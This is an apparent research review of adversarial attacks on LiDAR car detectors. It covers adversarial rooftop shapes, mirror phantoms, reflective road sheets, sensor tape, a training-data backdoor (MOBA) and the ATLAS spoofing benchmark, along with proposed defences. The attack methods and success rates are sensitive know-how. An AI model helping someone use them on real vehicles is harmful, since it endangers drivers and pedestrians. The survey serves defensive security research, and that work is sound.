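Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, looked for a single shape that would make a detector miss any car carrying it on the roof. A program started with a sphere, simulated the points a LiDAR would get from it, and changed the surface step by step to lower the detector's confidence in every bounding box near the car. The shapes could be up to 1.4 m wide and 1 m high.

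The test used 6,544 cars from KITTI. An attempt succeeded if the detector found the car without the load but not with it. A car counted as found only if the predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box, seen from above, so the detector may have noticed some of the "hidden" cars but boxed them badly. The table gives the success rate for shapes computed for the detector under test.

| Detector | What it works on | Success rate |
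|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, density version | grid cells weighted by their points | 80.9% |
| PIXOR | grid cells marked occupied or empty | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | learned features of columns | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | individual points | 32.3% |

Tu and colleagues think PointRCNN was the hardest to fool because every object point proposes a box, and the shape has to suppress all the proposals. The attack's success rate against PointRCNN was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance, as the points became sparser. PIXOR became much harder to fool when they gave it PointPillars' learned columns without changing the rest of the network.

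The attack loses much of its effect when the shape was computed for a different detector. The shape computed for PIXOR hid cars from PointPillars only 8.2% of the time, though the one computed for PointPillars hid cars from PIXOR 54.9% of the time.

Ordinary cargo also caused misses. PIXOR missed 23.3% of the cars it had previously detected when they carried an unmodified sofa on the roof, and 26.9% when they carried a canoe. When the program moved the sofa's surface by at most 3 cm, the miss rate with the sofa rose to 68.6%. The altered sofa still looked like a sofa, and a separate network trained to recognize furniture still classified it as one.

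Tu and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate by retraining PIXOR on scans with random shapes added to car roofs. When they computed a new shape against the retrained detector, the attack succeeded 14.4% of the time, down from 77.3%. AP on ordinary scans rose slightly, from 74.37 to 74.92. Training on shapes computed to fool the detector lowered the success rate further, to 10.8%, with an AP of 73.97. The team tested both methods only on PIXOR, and canoe-like shapes still succeeded almost a fifth of the time.

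### How much depends on the exact shape

All of those tests added simulated points to recorded scans. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an earlier test with a real object, a 3D-printed shape designed to go undetected itself, rather than to hide a car. A moving car scanned it, and Baidu's Apollo software missed it in all 36 scans. Apollo also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 scans. The two runs were too short to give a reliable rate, but they show that the effect can occur outside a simulation.

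*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the rooftop attack on five detectors and added a plain sphere for comparison. It measured success as the share of its AP that a detector lost, so its percentages are not comparable with Tu and colleagues' rates. The table shows the loss of 3D AP for cars on KITTI.

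| Detector | AP without a load | Lost to a plain sphere | Lost to Tu and colleagues' method | Lost to Cheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.57 | 26.3% | 36.3% | 44.0% |
| PointRCNN | 78.67 | 15.3% | 22.4% | 35.2% |
| PV-RCNN | 84.37 | 21.5% | 7.0% | 32.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 85.66 | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| SECOND | 81.82 | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.5% |

A 44% loss takes PointPillars from 77.57 to about 43.5. When Cheng and colleagues compared boxes from above, the losses were much smaller, between 8% and 24% for their own method. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from boxes with the wrong height, because a load makes a car look taller. A self-driving car would still brake for a vehicle whose box is too tall.

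The plain sphere was surprisingly effective, doing three times as much damage to PV-RCNN as Tu and colleagues' computed shape. On scans from a driving simulator, it hurt PV-RCNN and SECOND at least as much as any computed shape did. Some detectors, then, fail mostly because a car with something large on its roof is unfamiliar, and the exact shape matters less.

### How a mirror moves a point

A roadside mirror, like those that MirrorGuard searches for, can make a real object appear behind it. If the object is a wall, the LiDAR calculates

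measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the wall

and places the point in the direction in which it fired. With a mirror 6 m away and a wall 4 m from the mirror, the light covers 20 m in all and returns after about 67 ns. The LiDAR records a point 10 m away, 4 m behind the mirror, where there may be nothing but open road. Turning the mirror by 1° turns the reflected pulse by 2°, so a small movement of the mirror can shift the phantom a long way.

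A mirror can also hide an object. The mirror deflects pulses that would have hit the object, so the LiDAR either receives no return or records whatever it reflects, such as the ground.

### Mirrors in front of a real car

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in *Seeing is Deceiving*, using a commercial 128-beam spinning LiDAR on the roof of a car in a closed car park in dry weather. In the removal test, the car stood still with a traffic cone 4 m ahead and a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the scan at every mirror angle they tried. Autoware marked the spot as free space because it treated the reflected ground as road.

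In that test the mirror stood in the car's path, so the LiDAR missed two obstacles. A car that drove into the "free" space would hit the mirror before the cone. Cones are also small, and the test doesn't show how large a mirror someone would need to hide a car or a pedestrian at driving distances.

In the other test, the car drove towards mirrors beside a junction. Autoware's detector, CenterPoint, classified the phantom from the smallest mirror as an unknown object. It classified the phantoms from a larger mirror and the largest mirror as cars, with 65% and 74% confidence. Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive the route at 8 km/h, and the car stopped whenever a phantom appeared. Depending on the mirror's angle, it stopped well before the turn, partway into it, or abruptly when the phantom appeared a few metres ahead.

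They simulated what might happen in traffic. A car travelling at about 25 km/h stopped within roughly a second, decelerating at about 7 m/s², and the car behind ran into it. That is plausible braking for a real car, unlike the stop in Apollo's simulator in 2019. The collision depends on how closely the second car followed and how fast it reacted, both of which the researchers set. They also generated the phantom's points from formulas fitted to their car-park measurements, and reported results for only three mirror arrangements.

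The real-world tests used one family of spinning LiDARs at walking to jogging speed. Yahia and colleagues did not test rain, fog or faster driving, and they do not report the overall share of approaches in which a phantom appeared.

### Wet roads and glass

Wet asphalt, shop windows and polished car bodies reflect laser light like a mirror, though less perfectly. Yahia and colleagues note that robotics researchers have long dealt with such reflections when mapping buildings, usually by treating them as measurement noise.

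On a wet road, a pulse can bounce off the surface, hit the car ahead and return the same way. The LiDAR then records an upside-down copy of the car below the road. Software can discard points far underground, but VoxelNet, for example, keeps points down to about 1.3 m below the road. A car reflected in a window beside the street usually appears inside the building, where it does little harm. Glass at a corner could make it appear on the road that the vehicle carrying the LiDAR is about to turn into.

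### Why a camera may not settle it

A camera can show that a LiDAR detection on an empty road is a phantom, but Yahia and colleagues argue that the two sensors also disagree when there is no phantom. At night, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly, so software that deletes every object the camera can't confirm will sometimes delete a real one.

A camera may not expose a phantom object that a mirror creates in the LiDAR data. Visible light follows the same law of reflection as the laser, so a camera mounted close to the LiDAR can see the same object in the mirror, apparently at the same place behind it. If the object is a car, a network that detects cars in the image may then report it too.

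Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, which records heat instead of reflected light. The mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against warmer asphalt, and the spot where the LiDAR showed a car was the same temperature as the ground around it. They give example images but no detection or false-alarm rates, and they expect the method to work less well on hot days or with small, distant mirrors. They also propose a network that would recognize mirror-like returns from their brightness and pulse width, but they have not built it. It would need scans labelled with the material of each surface.

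### A shadow without a car

Several software checks treat the shadow behind an object as evidence that the object is real. Detectors also use shadows, although nobody designed them to. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid a flat reflective sheet on a road so that the LiDAR got no returns from that patch, and some detectors reported a car there.

A detector can learn to treat a car-sized gap in the LiDAR returns from the road as a sign of a car because of how its training data was labelled. KITTI's annotators marked cars they could identify from the camera images even when the LiDAR had hardly touched them. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no points and 2,820 contain ten or fewer.

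In a simulator, PointPillars reported a car in every scan when there was a gap in the returns 11 to 21 m ahead, and a version of SECOND did so when the gap was about 8 to 23 m ahead. PointRCNN never reported one, because it proposes boxes only from points it classifies as part of an object, and a gap contains no points.

Outdoors, with the LiDAR parked and 50 scans at each distance, the effect was much narrower.

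| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND (IoU version) | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Both detectors reported any box with a confidence above 0.1. Apollo uses a threshold that low, but many systems use a higher one, which might remove some of these phantoms. The distance at which the sheet works also depends on the sensor, because the gap looks like a shadow only if the beams strike the road at a suitable spacing. Rain, dirt and passing tyres spoil the sheet's reflection.

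The attack failed on PointPillars models trained on nuScenes or Lyft's data, whose annotators label only objects with at least one LiDAR point. It also became much weaker on KITTI when Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled that dataset by a similar rule, since models trained on the original labels had learned to detect cars with no points at all. The nuScenes and Lyft versions of PointPillars were still the easiest to fool with scattered false points in tests by Sato and colleagues, because they had learned to detect cars from very few points.

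Kobayashi and colleagues say the sheet can look like a puddle from a distance. A real puddle of about the right shape might sometimes produce the same phantom, but they did not test that.

Their defence, BBValidator, counts the points inside each reported box, leaving out a thin layer at the bottom that may contain road, and deletes the box if it finds too few. With suitable settings, it rejected the phantom in all 111 scans in which the attack had worked. PointPillars' AP on KITTI was 77.288 without the check and between 77.287 and 77.301 with it, depending on the settings. In a separate test with a high minimum count, the check deleted some real cars, though the camera still detected them. It can't remove a phantom that contains points.

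### Tape on the sensor

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented another kind of attack in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at the vehicle security workshop VehicleSec. The attacker places a particular tape over the LiDAR or the camera, according to Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026). Unlike attacks with a mirror or a sheet on the road, this one requires touching the car, but both sensors are usually within reach from outside.

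Judging by its name, the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive, whereas dirt on the window blocks light. If so, the effect would resemble that of a misaligned sensor. A LiDAR calculates each point's position from the angle at which it fired, so a pulse that leaves 1° off course misplaces a point 50 m away by 0.87 m. In the MultiCorrupt benchmark, rotating the LiDAR and camera 1° to 3° relative to each other in some frames lowered BEVFusion's detection score by about 30%. That figure comes from simulated misalignment, so it is only a rough guide to what tape would do.

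### Tampered training data

In all of the cases above, the detector was trained as its developers intended, and something outside it changed the scan. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that is faulty before the car leaves the factory. In a backdoor attack, someone alters part of the training data so that the network learns a hidden rule. This attack uses a small plate with an unusually reflective coating, disguised as a common window sticker. The attacker adds simulated points from the plate to cars in some of the training scans, then shrinks or deletes those cars' labels. A network trained on these scans learns that a car with the plate is tiny or isn't there.

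Researchers altered 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training scans, about 557, and trained four detectors on the resulting data. They also tested the attack physically, using a plate on a car and about 500 new LiDAR and camera recordings. In the version of the attack that shrinks predicted boxes, the success rate was 90.2% for PointPillars, 93.9% for VoxelNet, 94.0% for SECOND and 95.9% for MVX-Net, which also uses a camera. These rates measure how much the boxes shrank, not the share of cars that vanished. The version that makes cars disappear removed 95.3% of the boxes from VoxelNet's output but only 58.3% from MVX-Net's.

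MVX-Net failed even though its camera images were unaltered in training. It had learned to follow the LiDAR signal even when the images clearly showed the car.

With only 5% of the scans altered, about 186, the attack still had a success rate of 70% against VoxelNet and 65% against MVX-Net. Chaturvedi and colleagues credit much of MOBA's strength to careful modelling of how the coating reflects light. Their comparison supports this only partly, because the success rate against MVX-Net was still 91.8% when they gave the simulated points random brightness. The material of the real plate mattered more. Success rates were 37% and 78% with plates of other metals, and about 50% with paper ones.

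A mirror gives the LiDAR a false measurement, which may mislead any detector that receives it. In MOBA, the LiDAR correctly measures a real plate, and the fault is in the detector, which was tampered with during training. Every vehicle running that detector would miss the car whenever the plate appeared, while a detector trained on clean data would probably report the car as usual. Checks for false points, impossible shadows or jammed sectors would not flag the scan.

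Ordinary testing would not reveal the rule either, since the tampered detectors kept a mAP of about 90 on scans without the plate. Chaturvedi and colleagues call for defences that take materials into account but do not propose one. The attack requires a developer to train on data that a stranger could have altered, such as a public dataset passed from site to site. It also leaves traces in the labels. In the disappearing version, hundreds of training scans contain a car with plenty of points and no box around it, and a developer could look for such cars by comparing the labels with the points.

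## ATLAS: nine recent detectors under simulated spoofing

Most of the spoofing tests described so far used detectors from 2018 to 2021, such as PointPillars, SECOND and PointRCNN. ATLAS, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in June 2026, tests nine newer ones on driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset with simulated spoofing added. The more accurate detectors generally missed fewer hidden cars but reported more phantoms.

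### How the benchmark simulates an attack

The benchmark has more than 460,000 scans, made up of twelve altered copies of Waymo's validation set of 195 driving sequences. In six copies the attack adds a phantom car, and in the other six it hides a real one. The attack alternates between 32 scans off and 32 scans on, so it lasts 3.2 s at a time and about half of the scans are clean.

Each phantom is a copy of the returns from a real vehicle elsewhere in the dataset. The phantoms have 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points and are placed 15 to 20 m ahead of the car carrying the LiDAR. The rear of a real car at that distance returns about 350 points to a scanner like KITTI's, so the smallest phantoms are too sparse for their distance, while the largest have enough points.

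In three of the six injection copies, the phantom keeps its position relative to the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other three, it stays at one spot on the road and is 15 to 20 m away only in the last scan of the attack. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, this stationary phantom first appears almost 50 m away, where a real car returns fewer than 50 points.

The removal attacks are based on measurements that Sato and colleagues made with real equipment. The program picks a real vehicle and deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide around it. It also simulates the equipment's failures, so the attack does not fire in some scans. The success rates exclude those scans.

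Zhang and colleagues judge both kinds of attack at an IoU of 0.7.

### Phantoms

Five of the nine detectors use one scan at a time. CenterFormer and DSVT use attention to link separate parts of the scene, and LoGoNet adds camera images. PHiM can process slices of a scan as they arrive instead of waiting 0.1 s for a full turn. *Towards Streaming LiDAR Object Detection with Point Clouds as Egocentric Sequences* (2025) introduced PHiM. Two members of the ATLAS team, Mellon Zhang and Glen Chou, also worked on PHiM.

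The other four combine several scans. One, a version of CenterPoint, merges the points of four scans. MSF and PTT are two-stage detectors that refine the boxes this version proposes. MSF looks up points from the last four or eight scans, while PTT uses points from the current scan and boxes from the last 32.

The table gives mAP without an attack, at the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels, and attack success rates for the largest phantoms and the widest removal sector.

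| Detector | Scans | mAP | Phantom moving with the car | Phantom fixed on the road | Real car hidden, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 10% | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 12% | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 23% | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 20% | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 28% | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, four scans | 4 | 69.1 | 29% | 45% | 59% |
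| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 35% | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 35% | 50% | 50% |

Phantoms fixed on the road fooled every detector more often than those moving with the car. Fixed phantoms probably do better because they spend most of the attack farther away, where a phantom needs fewer points to look real. With 100–200 points, they fooled the detectors at rates of 14% to 23%.

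The usual accuracy score, mAP, barely reflects this failure. CenterPoint's mAP fell from 65.7 to 65.2 in the setting where it reported a third of the phantoms, and PTT's stayed at 74.9 while it reported half of them. The nine detectors lost an average of 0.7 points. One extra false alarm per scan has little effect on mAP, which also averages in scores for pedestrians and cyclists, classes the attack does not imitate.

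Raising the confidence threshold would not solve the problem. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the reported phantoms had a confidence above 0.7. PHiM was the exception, with most of its phantoms below 0.4 when they moved with the car. Real cars that survived a removal attack usually had much lower confidence than before, so a higher threshold would also discard many of them.

LoGoNet's camera did not help much. The attack does not alter the images, so they show no vehicle at the phantom's location, yet LoGoNet reported 37% of the fixed phantoms, compared with 32% for CenterPoint. LoGoNet uses image features to enrich the LiDAR features and has no step that checks whether the two sensors agree. One detector is not enough to judge camera fusion in general, though, since most of the fusion detectors that Hallyburton and colleagues tested rejected nearly all isolated phantoms.

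### Hidden cars

How many of a car's points survived mattered more than the width of the sector.

| | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points deleted in the sector | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| CenterPoint | 90% | 100% | 96% | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| CenterPoint, four scans | 75% | 94% | 83% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| PTT | 68% | 99% | 79% | 79% | 51% | 50% |

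The 20° attack, which deletes every point, succeeded at least 94% of the time against each of the nine detectors. The 60° attack leaves a tenth of the points, or about 35 on a car that would return 350, and PTT still detected half of the cars. But a 60° sector is 23 m across at a distance of 20 m, so the attack also removes points from objects next to the target. CenterPoint's mAP fell to 60.7 in this setting.

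The removal rates probably include some cars that the detector would have missed anyway, because Zhang and colleagues' formula divides missed targets by all targets. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* uses a stricter rule that excludes objects the detector missed in the clean scan.

### Why the two kinds of robustness trade off

Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors by resistance to each kind of attack, and the two rankings were nearly opposite (R² = 0.87). They describe this as a trade-off that comes with better performance on clean data. The number of scans each detector uses explains the results at least as well. The four detectors that use several scans have the four highest rates for phantoms fixed on the road and the four lowest for hidden cars. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-4f but behaves like the other single-scan detectors.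 The four-scan CenterPoint is less accurate than DSVT but behaves like MSF-4f.

The two versions of CenterPoint, which use one scan and four, give the clearest comparison. Using four scans raised the attack success rate for fixed phantoms from 32% to 45% and lowered it for hidden cars from 77% to 59%. Merging scans could cause both changes. A fixed phantom that persists for four scans has four times as many points in the merged cloud. A real car that loses 90% of its points in each of four scans keeps as many in total as a car that loses 60% in one.

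The rate also seems to rise with accuracy, mainly for phantoms moving with the car. Among the single-scan detectors, it is 10% for CenterPoint, the least accurate, and 28% for DSVT, the most accurate.

Part of the trade-off may come from the scoring rule. A detector that draws more accurate boxes will more often reach an IoU of 0.7 with a phantom, which raises its injection rate, and with a half-erased car, which lowers its removal rate. Both would happen even if it detected the objects no more often than a detector with less accurate boxes.

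MSF-8f's results are consistent with this. It can only refine boxes that the four-scan CenterPoint proposes, yet it detected 54% of the phantoms, compared with 45% for that CenterPoint alone. The additional phantoms must already have been among the proposals, with boxes that fitted too loosely or confidence scores that were too low.

*ATLAS-nuScenes*, a later anonymous release, extends the benchmark to nuScenes. Its IoU threshold for success is 0.3, which should reduce the effect. It includes attacked scans but no detector results.

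### The case against pasted training objects

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why better detectors accept more phantoms. One is that a detector with a memory carries false points forward from scan to scan. The other, which they favour, is ground-truth sampling, which pastes labelled objects from other scans into a scene during training. A pasted car resembles a spoofed one because both consist of realistic returns in a place where no car stood. A detector trained on thousands of pasted cars may therefore have learned to accept spoofed ones too.

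*Real-Aug* (2023) provides some outside support for this. It describes a method that pastes objects only in physically reasonable places and mixes in unaltered scans. In its example scenes, detectors trained this way produce fewer false alarms than detectors trained with ordinary pasting. These false alarms are ordinary mistakes, however, and the paper did not test the method on spoofed points.

The direct test would be to train the same detector twice, with and without pasting, and attack both. Neither the ATLAS paper nor its appendix includes this test. Nor do Zhang and colleagues list which of their nine detectors they trained with pasted objects, and common practice varies:

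- The original CenterPoint paper, *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (2020), reports pasting for nuScenes and doesn't mention it for Waymo.
- *DSVT* (2023) reports using it on Waymo but switching it off for the last pass through the training data.
- *MT-Net Submission to the Waymo 3D Detection Leaderboard* (2022) also lists fading out pasted objects among its training options.

The simulated phantoms also differ from pasted cars more than the explanation suggests, because an ATLAS phantom casts a LiDAR shadow and a pasted car often does not. A phantom with 500 or more points looks much like a real parked car, so a good car detector would probably find it, however the detector was trained.

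Pasting also does not obviously explain the gap between the one-scan and four-scan versions of CenterPoint, unless the two trained on different mixtures of pasted objects.

### A memory module

The main evidence that Zhang and colleagues give for the pasting explanation is an experiment with a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT). They added it near the start of PHiM, before the network looks for objects. LOT works in four steps:

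1. A small network estimates how likely each voxel is to contain part of an object.
2. The module flattens these estimates into an overhead map and divides it into sectors.
3. A second network predicts the map for the next sector from the sectors before it.
4. LOT averages the prediction with what the sensor measured, and deletes voxels with a low result.

PHiM was trained with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data. Averaged over the six removal settings, LOT lowered the attack success rate from 94.1% to 92.1%, with the largest drops, of more than 4 points, for the 50° and 60° sectors. Averaged over the six injection settings, it raised the rate from 19.8% to 22.2%.

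Zhang and colleagues argue that pasting is the likelier cause because LOT's memory covers only one scan, so errors cannot have built up over time. But a test without any memory of earlier scans can't rule out that such memory makes the other detectors worse, and this test doesn't vary the pasting either. LOT raised PHiM's mAP on clean scans from 49.0 to 54.3, so the modified network was a better detector. Its scores then shifted by about 2 points in each direction, the same pattern seen across the nine detectors, and more accurate boxes might produce that pattern.

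### The latest scan counts most

Zhang and colleagues also tested the multi-scan detectors as an attack began and ended. For the four-scan CenterPoint and a 40° removal sector, the success rate was about 47% when only the latest scan was attacked and about 90% when all four were. One scan later, with the latest scan clean and the other three still attacked, it fell to about 15%. PTT's rate fell from about 85% to 10% at the same point, although 31 of its 32 sets of boxes came from attacked scans.

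These detectors therefore recover within about a tenth of a second when an attack stops. When an attack starts, the clean older scans help at first, saving about half of the targets in the first attacked scan. This lasts only until attacked scans fill the memory, which takes 0.4 s for a four-scan detector.

An attacker who can keep the attack going gains from this design, and one whose equipment often misses loses.

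### Other studies of recent detectors

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis*, published in July 2026, reached a related conclusion with different attacks. Four of its five attacks use the detector's internals to calculate which points to add, delete or shift. The newer detectors were as vulnerable as the older ones, but which attack did the most damage depended on the design. On nuScenes, PointPillars lost 85.4% of its AP for cars to added points and 10.0% to shifted points, while CenterPoint lost 3.9% and 65.5%. PillarNeSt, which is also column-based but much more accurate than PointPillars, still lost 32.2% to added points. ATLAS includes no column-based detectors, so its injection rates may not cover the designs that are easiest to fool.

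The fifth attack, which needs no knowledge of the detector and makes small, concealed changes, lowered AP by at most about 2.6%. The study concludes that detectors resist black-box attacks well. ATLAS, whose attacks are all black-box, contradicts this for larger changes.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, from June 2026, examines which parts of an object a detector relies on. PointPillars and SECOND relied mostly on a few regions of a car, and removing those regions hid the car while disturbing 25% to 50% less of the scan than earlier attacks did. The pattern was similar for both detectors on KITTI and nuScenes. Pedestrian detection depended on even fewer regions.

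In the ATLAS removal tests, Zhang and colleagues delete points at random within the sector, so the surviving tenth is spread over the whole car. Detectors would probably miss the car more often if the same number of points survived only in an unimportant part of it. The frustum study used two older detectors, so it is unknown whether MSF or PTT rely on equally few regions.

The frustum study also retested the 2022 check that searches for shadows without objects, rebuilding it from the published description. On 7,481 clean KITTI scans, the rebuilt check raised a false alarm in 61%, mostly because it mistook naturally sparse background for shadows. The original had a false-alarm rate of 11.9%. The rebuilding may explain some of the difference, although one of the researchers, Soteris Demetriou, had co-written the original.

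### What the simulation assumes

Zhang and colleagues simulated their attacks by deleting points from recorded LiDAR data. Their removal rates come from real equipment, but the recordings come from a different LiDAR. Deleting points is also a simplification, because real jamming mostly scatters them.

The injection tests make a stronger assumption, that the attacker can add up to 1,000 points in the exact shape of a car, with no scatter, for 3.2 s at a time. Sato and colleagues could inject a chosen shape into only one of the nine LiDARs they tested, a 2016 model, so the ATLAS injection rates are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker could do to a new car today. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real spoofing equipment to future work, but they have released the program that generates the scans so that others can change these assumptions.
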